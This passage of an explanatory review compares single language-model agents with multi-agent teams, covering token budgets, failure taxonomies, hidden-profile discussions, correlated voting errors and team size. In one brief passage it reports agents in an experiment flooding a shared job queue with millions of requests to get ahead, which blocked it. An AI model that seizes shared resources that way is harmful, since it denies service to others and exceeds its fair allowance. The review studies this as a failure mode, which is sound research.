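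The revised study also defines error amplification at the task level, as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. These ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates imply ratios of 1.18 for the independent team (a 63.0% failure rate against the single agent's 53.4%) and 1.01 for the centralised team (53.7% against 53.4%). The centralised team was somewhat more reliable than the independent team, but no more reliable than a single agent.

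There is other evidence that checking helps. Teams whose members or coordinator could check one another's work made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent. The independent team made 4.6% more. That team had no step that compared its outputs, so the difference shows the value of having some check, which could also be a vote.

### Larger and more varied teams

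Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns each arrangement used and extended it to larger teams. For *n* agents, it gives 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns, or about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. If ten agents had to share 4,800 tokens, each turn would have about 30, barely enough for a sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore expect reasoning to get worse under a fixed token budget once a team has more than three or four agents.

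Their own tests with up to nine agents gave less clear results. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the centralised team improved little with more than five agents.

The limit also depends on how the agents communicate. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system without a coordinator, in which agents publish messages to a shared store much like Hearsay-II's blackboard. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the poor results of other large teams to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a team with a fixed budget gains in some conditions and collapses in others, and concludes that simply adding agents will not help in the conditions where it collapses.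 The paper tests the model only on a small artificial example.

In nearly all of the original study, each team consisted of copies of one model with the same tools. The experiment varied which agents could talk to each other but hardly varied what each agent was good at, so it does not test Minsky's main reason for dividing a mind, which was that the parts work in different ways.

The closest it came was a test on BrowseComp-Plus of 13 teams that mixed different models, usually a stronger and a weaker one from the same company. The mixed centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made only of the stronger model. The mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger members.

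These tests also compared a weak coordinator of strong sub-agents with a strong coordinator of weak ones. Strong sub-agents gave the better result for all three companies' models:

| Models | Strong coordinator, weak sub-agents | Weak coordinator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but they go against the common practice of giving the coordinator the best model, as Anthropic did in its research system. The choice of coordinator mattered far more in HuggingGPT, where the specialists already had distinct skills and the coordinator had to pick the right ones. On BrowseComp-Plus the sub-agents do the searching, and a good coordinator can't make up for a page they all missed.

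## One agent against a team when computation and money are counted

Kim and colleagues probably gave their teams more computation than the single agent, so their results don't show which would do better with equal computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave the single agent and the teams the same limit on thinking tokens. They also argued mathematically that a single agent should do at least as well as a team.

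### Why a message can't improve on its source

The argument relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If two answers are equally likely, a document that shows which is correct carries one bit about the answer, while a document that leaves them equally likely carries none.

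Call the correct answer *Y* and the single agent's full context *C*, including its reasoning so far. In a team, one agent turns that material into a message *M*, and the next agent works from the message. The argument then has three steps:

1. The message depends only on *C*, apart from chance differences in wording. Anyone who already has *C* learns nothing more about *Y* from reading *M*.
2. Under that condition, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives *I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*), where *I* is mutual information. Rewriting a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
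3. The best possible guess from *C* is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible guess from *M*. An agent with *C* could always write the same message, ignore everything else, and guess from the message exactly as the team would.

Suppose the trip to Lisbon and Porto includes a train on Sunday. The morning train is better, but track work cancels it on half of all Sundays, and a note under the timetable marks each cancellation. The afternoon train always runs. A single agent that reads the timetable learns whether the morning train is running, which is one bit of information, and always chooses correctly. In a team, suppose the route module reads the timetable and reports "two trains, €25 each" whether or not there is a note. The report carries no information about which train to book, so a coordinator that sees only the report is right half the time.

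A better summary would lose less information. If the module mentions half of the cancellations, a quarter of its reports contain one. For those reports, the coordinator correctly books the afternoon train. A third of the other reports omit a cancellation, so the coordinator should book the morning train and will be right two-thirds of the time. Its overall accuracy is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%, and the report carries about 0.31 bits.

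### When the argument doesn't apply

The argument assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. If a sub-agent can open a hotel's private records and the single agent can't, the sub-agent's report may contain new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result, that exchanging messages can't add information about the answer if the agents' private evidence adds none beyond what they all share.

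Private evidence makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the agents still have to pass it on and interpret it correctly. Some evidence is useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. One or two of the numbers give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. A coordinator that dropped one report because it seemed uninformative could only guess.

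A single agent with the same tools can collect the same facts, but they all have to fit in one context window. If they don't, it too has to summarise them, and could lose the same note about the train.

The single agent must also use its context well. The theorem compares the best possible guesses from two texts, but a language model may fall far short of these. It may fail to use a sentence in a long record that it would have used in a short summary. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams will become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly.

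Finally, the theorem covers the information in a text but not the computation needed to extract it, so it takes an experiment to show which design makes better use of 1,000 tokens.

### The same limit on thinking

Tran and Kiela tested questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and used only the MuSiQue questions that need four steps. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

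- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into ordered steps, each worker does one step and passes on its result, and a final agent combines the results.
- **Parallel subtasks:** workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, criticise each other and revise.
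- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The single agent could spend the whole thinking budget in one call, while a team divided it among its workers. The researchers also tested a single agent with an extra instruction to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, which encouraged it to think for longer. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions:

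| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Single, longer thinking | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
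| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The ordinary single agent had the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 points at 10,000.

Agents often used far less than their token budget. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, the single Qwen agent used 1,462 on average and answered 27.1% of questions correctly, while the debating team used 4,465 and answered 24.4% correctly. The single agent was therefore more accurate with about a third of the tokens, which is stronger evidence against the team than the same accuracies with equal token use would have been.

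At 100 tokens, debate beat the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela attribute this exception to the budget being too small for any design to reason usefully. But debate may have led because Gemini teams exceeded the budget, since Google treats a Gemini thinking budget as a guide and not a strict limit. On FRAMES, with 100 tokens requested, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported using 84 tokens as a single agent and scored 36.8%, while as a debating team it reported using 317 and scored 64.9%. Qwen and DeepSeek kept to the limit, and debate led by only about 2 points on average with them. The budget also didn't count the answers that agents wrote after thinking, and a team writes more of these.

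Gemini 2.5 Pro also complicates the comparison at larger budgets. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent 41.9%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. When told to think for longer, the single agent scored 45.5%, close enough to debate that the difference could be chance. The reported number of thinking tokens was twice as high for debate as for the single agent given this instruction, but Gemini's counts are hard to interpret. In one test, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 thinking tokens, although its visible reasoning came to only about 359.

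The result held with newer models. When thinking was not limited, the single agent scored higher than the sequential team on MuSiQue with all five Gemini versions tested, up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, but the difference was 0.3 points or less in four of them.

Tran and Kiela also examined where the sequential team and the single agent disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the team's 124 losses, its reasoning contained the correct answer but its final reply did not.

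The experiment tests the mathematical argument only in part. Every worker and the final agent received the original question, so no agent could miss a fact in it because a summary left it out, as happened when the route module's report omitted the note about the train. Messages could only leave out another agent's reasoning. The results are therefore mainly evidence that splitting up a chain of reasoning wastes computation on questions like these. The study didn't test teams that use tools.

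Earlier research shows a similar pattern when the single agent gets more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single agent that gave one answer. In each case, the same study had also tested a single agent that combined several answers, and the team no longer won against that agent in 53 of the 123 comparisons.

### Damaged reasoning and long records

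To test their prediction about poor use of context, Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the reasoning of the Qwen agents. After an agent had finished thinking, a program deleted some of the words, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or added irrelevant sentences. The agent then answered from the damaged text. Random replacement had the clearest effect:

| Share of the reasoning replaced | Single agent | Sequential team |
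|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The team had a smaller lead, about 1 point, when 70% of the words were masked. The single agent stayed ahead when 70% were deleted, and it led at every level of added distraction.

The team's score hardly changed when most of its reasoning was nonsense, probably because its workers also passed on short written results, which the program did not damage. If so, those results served as a backup. This supports the prediction that a team can beat a single agent that can't use its own record, but real records more often fail by becoming too long than by having random words inserted.

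Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, studied that more realistic problem. They compare two costs: the extra errors an agent makes as its context grows, and the errors that arise when one agent passes a summary to another. Their example is a ledger that an agent checks one transaction at a time. Suppose each transaction adds 400 tokens and raises the chance of an error at every later step by about 0.2 percentage points. The alternative is a chain of agents that each check one transaction and pass on a summary, where each handoff adds about 2.15 points of risk. For a ledger of *L* transactions, the extra risks add up to roughly:

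- Single agent: 0.002 × [1 + 2 + … + (*L* − 1)] = 0.001 × *L* × (*L* − 1)
- Chain of agents: 0.0215 × (*L* − 1)

These are equal when *L* is 21.5, so the single agent is better up to 21 transactions and the chain is better from 22. Under the same assumptions, a long chain does best when each agent hands off after four or five transactions rather than after every one. If errors did not increase with length, the single agent would never do worse than the chain, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

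Anchan and Sen then tested their model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some entries referred to a transaction 3 to 12 steps earlier by its number alone, so a summary that left out that transaction's amount would cause an error. They measured how quickly a single agent got worse and how much each handoff lowered the success rate, and predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent on ledgers of about 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test ledgers near the predicted crossover of about 10 transactions.

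The measured harm from a long context depends on what counts as an error. In a separate test, the same model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with almost no text and 6% with the most, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. A program that looked for that line would have rejected a quarter of the replies with the longest text. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might have prevented these omissions.

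A fresh context also doesn't require another agent, because one agent can summarise its own record and start again from the summary. The ledger test therefore supports dividing a long record, but gives no separate reason to use specialists or a coordinator.

Anchan and Sen also describe a much larger gain for a team. Jwalapuram and colleagues measured it on calculations about investors whose transactions were buried in long price tables. Experts designed a team with separate agents to extract the data and do the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code controlled the order of work. With GPT-5, a vote among a single agent's answers scored 57.0 and cost $478, while the team scored 96.5 and cost $555. The gain depended on the design, since six automatic methods for building teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task at two to five times the cost. It also depended on the model.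 GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the expert design, probably because it could not reliably do even the small parts.

### One agent in every role

If all members of a team are copies of one model, a single agent can try to do all their jobs. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, did this in one continuous conversation. The program adds the instructions for each role in turn, and the model replies in that role, first as the planner, then as the programmer, and so on.

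In principle, a single agent can write exactly what the team would have written. For this to happen, the same model must receive the same text at each turn, and any randomness in its replies must also be the same. The tools must always give the same results for the same inputs, and the choice of the next role must depend only on the conversation.

A single agent can also be cheaper than a team because its language model can store its calculations on text it has already processed, in a KV cache, and reuse them. Separate agents with separate records often have to process the same background again.

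Xu and colleagues tested two sets of teams on programming, mathematics and reading questions, all with GPT-4o mini. AFlow, an existing search program, designed one set, and their own program, OneFlow, designed the other. Averaging the scores and adding up the costs over six benchmarks gives:

| | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one direct answer | 72.9 | not reported |
| AFlow's design, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
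| AFlow's design, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow's design, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow's design, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Working through several steps raised the score by about 6 points, but giving the steps to separate agents added little or nothing. The savings from using one agent are less certain, because its costs were estimated assuming it could reuse all its stored calculations. In a direct speed test with the smaller Qwen-3 8B, one agent took about as long as the separate agents.

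The replacement worked worst for AFlow's design on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The score fell from 72.1 to 68.4. This may be because the single agent kept the whole conversation in its context, while each separate agent received only what the design passed to it. The score for OneFlow's simpler design did not fall on the same questions.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each agent's role into a skill and had GPT-4o mini use all the skills in one reply. For a mathematics problem, the reply had separate sections for breaking the problem down, solving it and checking the solution. Compared with teams of three or four agents, this used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both designs scored 100% on programming,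 but that test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so it provides little evidence about quality.

Li identifies several kinds of team that one agent can't faithfully replace. An agent that writes five attempts in one conversation sees the earlier attempts while writing the later ones, so the attempts are not independent and voting among them helps less. One agent also can't hide information from itself, so it can't stand in for a team whose members have private knowledge, and it is a poor substitute for debaters with opposing aims. It can't faithfully replace a team of different models either, because one model can't reproduce what another would have written.

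This last limit matches Minsky's reason for dividing a mind, but mixing models doesn't necessarily improve results. Xu and colleagues also had AFlow design a team from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often involve arithmetic, the mixed team scored 85.5, which was higher than any design that used only GPT-4o mini but lower than the 87.5 scored by a team that used only Claude. The mixed team had the highest score on two of the other five benchmarks, by less than half a point each, and the lowest score of all the designs on HumanEval. This was one automatic design with two models, so a careful division of work between models with different strengths might do much better.

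A single agent also picks the wrong skill more often when it has too many to choose from. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked them to pick the right one for each task. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% with 200.

Similarity between skills caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. Adding one similar skill for each original, such as calculating an average alongside calculating a sum, reduced accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points.

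Grouping the skills recovered part of the loss. GPT-4o mini's accuracy with large libraries rose from about 45% to about 84% when it first chose a group of similar skills and then a skill within that group. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 63% to 72%. The groups serve a similar purpose to the administrators in Minsky's theory, but inside one agent. Newer models may handle much larger libraries, and Li measured only the choice of skill, not whether the agent finished the task.

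### Fifty web applications

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists five measures besides thinking tokens that a comparison should report: total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts and tool use. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports money and time for two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Each model built 50 complete web applications from written descriptions, both as a single agent and as a lead with up to five sub-agents at once. Both leads received the same instruction to divide the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then combine and check the results. Other agents graded each application by clicking through it in a browser, and the score is the share of these tests that it passed. Vals AI ran every combination at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks:

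| Model and effort | Score, single / team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per application, single / team | Median time in minutes, single / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12 / 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38 / 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20 / 27 |
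| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 / $122 | 75 / 174 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant gain. That gain (*p* = 0.005) is unlikely to be luck, because if teams made no difference, four comparisons would produce at least one result that strong only about 2% of the time.

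The team's gain may still come from the extra computation. Raising the single agent's effort to maximum improved its score by 11.4 points, more than using the team did, but added $3.60 per application, compared with $1.85 for the team. Each extra point therefore cost about 32 cents with maximum effort and 25 cents with the team. Vals AI did not test a single agent at the medium-effort team's cost of $3.07. A straight line between the two single-agent results gives about 83.5% at that cost, close to the team's 84.9%. The true figure could be higher, because extra effort usually helps most at first. The team was reasonable value, especially as it took a third as long as the maximum-effort single agent, but the test doesn't show that it scored higher than a single agent would have for the same money.

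Most of the additional cost came from rereading. Each sub-agent had its own copy of the description and its own record of work, and sent both to the model again with every call. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but at maximum effort the Claude sub-agents reread a median of 224 million tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The two leads also organised the work differently. GPT-6 Sol divided each application among parallel sub-agents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Claude Opus 5.5 usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. This was a sensible precaution against mismatched parts, but each wave had to wait for the one before it, and Claude's teams took longer than its single agents at both effort levels.

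In this test, switching models was better value than adding sub-agents. A single Claude agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while a team of GPT-6 Sol agents at maximum effort scored 90.4% for $8.54.

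## How teams of agents lose information and repeat errors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records of agent teams at work to find the causes of their failures, which scores alone don't show. The records came from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and covered programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The teams used models of GPT-4o's generation.

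Human experts first studied 150 of the records without a fixed list of failures to look for. They grouped what they found, labelled the same records separately, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement eventually reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the finished list to the full collection:

| Group | Failure | What happens | Share of failures |
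|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Losing history | An agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | Agents continue after the task is done | 12.4% |
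| Between agents | Resetting the conversation | A discussion starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking | An agent proceeds with unclear instructions | 6.8% |
| | Derailment | The team drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | An agent fails to pass on something relevant | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
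| Checking | Stopping early | The team ends before it has finished | 6.2% |
| | Missing or partial checks | Nobody tests the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Wrong checks | A checker approves a faulty result | 9.1% |

In one case, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as Qd4, but the finished program took pairs of coordinates instead.

A single agent can also make several of the most common errors, such as repeating a step, missing a requirement or acting against its own reasoning. Cemri and colleagues did not count these failures in single agents, so their percentages describe how teams fail but don't measure how much of the failure comes from dividing the work.

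They also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its model. The original system completed 25.0% of a set of programming requests correctly. Clearer role instructions, which let only the senior agent in a conversation end it, raised this to 34.4%. A new workflow, in which the agents kept revising until a senior agent confirmed that they had dealt with every objection, gave 40.6%, so most of the programs still failed. On a set of 32 requests, these figures correspond to 8, 11 and 13 correct programs.

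Faulty checks are also more common in failed runs than in successful ones with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents that investigate faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, a faulty check occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With two other models, the figures were 83% against 43% and 94% against 50%. Part of this gap is true by definition, because approving a wrong final answer counts as a faulty check.

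Withheld information and ignored input together account for less than 3% of the failures, but this is weak evidence that teams rarely lose information. The agents in each system studied shared an orchestrator and workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, so they had few private facts to withhold. That paper also lists failures for agents with separate information, and some of these are missing from the table, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

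### Facts that only one agent has

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a test of this problem for human groups, called the hidden-profile task. The facts that every member has favour a wrong choice, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among them. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of such studies found that groups spend much more time on facts they all share than on facts only one member has.

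Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents in August 2026. Each group discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time. In groups of the other Claude models, this happened only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. If four agents voted at random, a majority would choose the right option 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all.

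*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar gap with 15 models from four developers. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information.

In one of their tasks, four agents must decide whether to go to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all have information that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

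- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the agents can still reach by road. No private fact is decisive by itself, so an agent may not recognise that its fact matters.

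To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the groups communicated on 18 tasks:

| Correct choices | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

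Both models could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. The summaries helped GPT-4.1 little because they could not include facts that no agent had mentioned. Even when told to share all their information, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly only 46.7% of the time on three of these tasks, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with complete information.

Agents can easily share everything they know when each has one extra sentence, but this is much less practical when each has read 50,000 tokens of documents. The two-round exchange is then the more useful fix. The agents in these experiments were equals, so the tests don't measure how much information a central coordinator would lose. A coordinator could require such an exchange, but it would still have to ask the right questions. In the Lisbon example, a route module might leave out a cancelled train because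 the coordinator hadn't asked about cancellations.

When privacy rules or separate owners keep the facts apart, no single agent can have them all, so the practical problem is getting the agents to share the ones that matter.

### Why more votes may not correct a mistake

When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same programming project, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a limited job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they blocked the queue. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

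Copies that act alike also make the same mistakes, which weakens a majority vote. In the earlier calculation, a model answered 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a majority of nine independent attempts was right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that every copy gets the same 20% of questions wrong and has an independent 87.5% chance of answering each of the others correctly. One copy still scores 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. A majority of nine gets almost all the other questions right but still misses the shared 20%, so it scores about 80%, as would a majority of a thousand.

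*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the fraction of cases in which a shared influence makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, voting eventually finds the right answer, although it takes more votes than it would if members' mistakes were independent.

Real models share many of their mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The median was 1.00 for repeated answers from one model, and a vote among three such answers brought almost no improvement. For open models from different families, the average was about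 0.6.

If every voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a chosen point. For *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is Φ(−0.524 / 0.775), or about 25%. An unlimited committee of different models would therefore reduce a 30% error rate by only five percentage points. With a correlation of 1, it would not reduce it at all.

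The effect is larger still for numerical estimates. If the right answer is 1,000 and a model's answers scatter around 10,000, averaging more of them gives a steadier estimate of 10,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.51 million answers to questions that call for rough estimates. The part of the error that every copy of a model shared on a question accounted for about 91% of the variation. The number of independent estimates that *N* copies are worth is

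*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*]

With *N* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.906, this is about 1.1. Using a team of 30 instead of a single agent reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but hardly changed the shared error.

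These were open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, most of them small, and averaging may work especially badly for rough estimates. Voting helped more in some of the earlier tests of debate. It works best against occasional slips, which vary between attempts, and worst against errors the model has learned.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture significantly outperformed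 the best team of copies.

These results suggest that the variety Minsky argued for requires more than giving agents different names, roles or even developers, because such agents can still make the same mistakes. Giving them separate evidence or tools may help more, as touch helped the block-building robot when its camera gave misleading information.

### Which member to believe

In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, the best single model scored 90.5%, but the majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the poor vote to shared misconceptions, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a team could have done much better than any of its members if it had identified which model was right each time.

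Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether discussion helps a team do this. Four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In some tests, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise for that question. These are the percentages of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
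|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues emphasise that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Here the best member is whichever one did best on each question, which nobody can identify in advance. The teams were within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and clearly behind it only on MATH-500. When told which member to trust, they scored higher than the best single model on four of the five. This suggests that a coordinator could help if it can recognise expertise before it has the answers.

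In another of their tests, teams of older, smaller models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had the correct reasoning from NASA, but the team's ranking contained 79% more error than the expert's own. Teams that were told who the expert was did no better, with 82% more error than the expert.

Teams fell further behind their expert the more they compromised, and did better when members deferred to the expert. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called this a valid point but still proposed a compromise position. Compromise did limit the damage when the researchers told one member to give the worst possible advice.

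### What happens as teams grow

Both problems were worse in larger teams. The Moon-landing teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two members to four and eight. In the hidden-profile tests by Li and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

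Anthropic studied much larger teams by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and each group had 12 hours to work, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, while others received a list of teams to form, such as programming, art and testing. In the remaining groups, one agent was the chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it.

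The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and confusing controls. This is weak evidence against having a coordinator, because a test in which every design fails cannot show which would produce the better game. It does show that appointing a leader is not enough to make a large group work well.

Anthropic also measured what share of the agents' proposed changes entered the main version of the code. This share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few entered the main version. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

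Newer models got most of their changes accepted, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because each agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so few changes conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. The decline with size is therefore partly a weakness of particular models, although an accepted change may not have improved the game.

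In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for an efficient team size in web development by building eight applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, with 1 to 32 agents. On most of the tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimal size.

The results give no reason to prefer eight agents to one. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, even though use per agent fell. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and a team of eight used 400,000, for example, use per agent would halve, but the application would take four times as many tokens. This part of the study also did not measure the quality of the applications.

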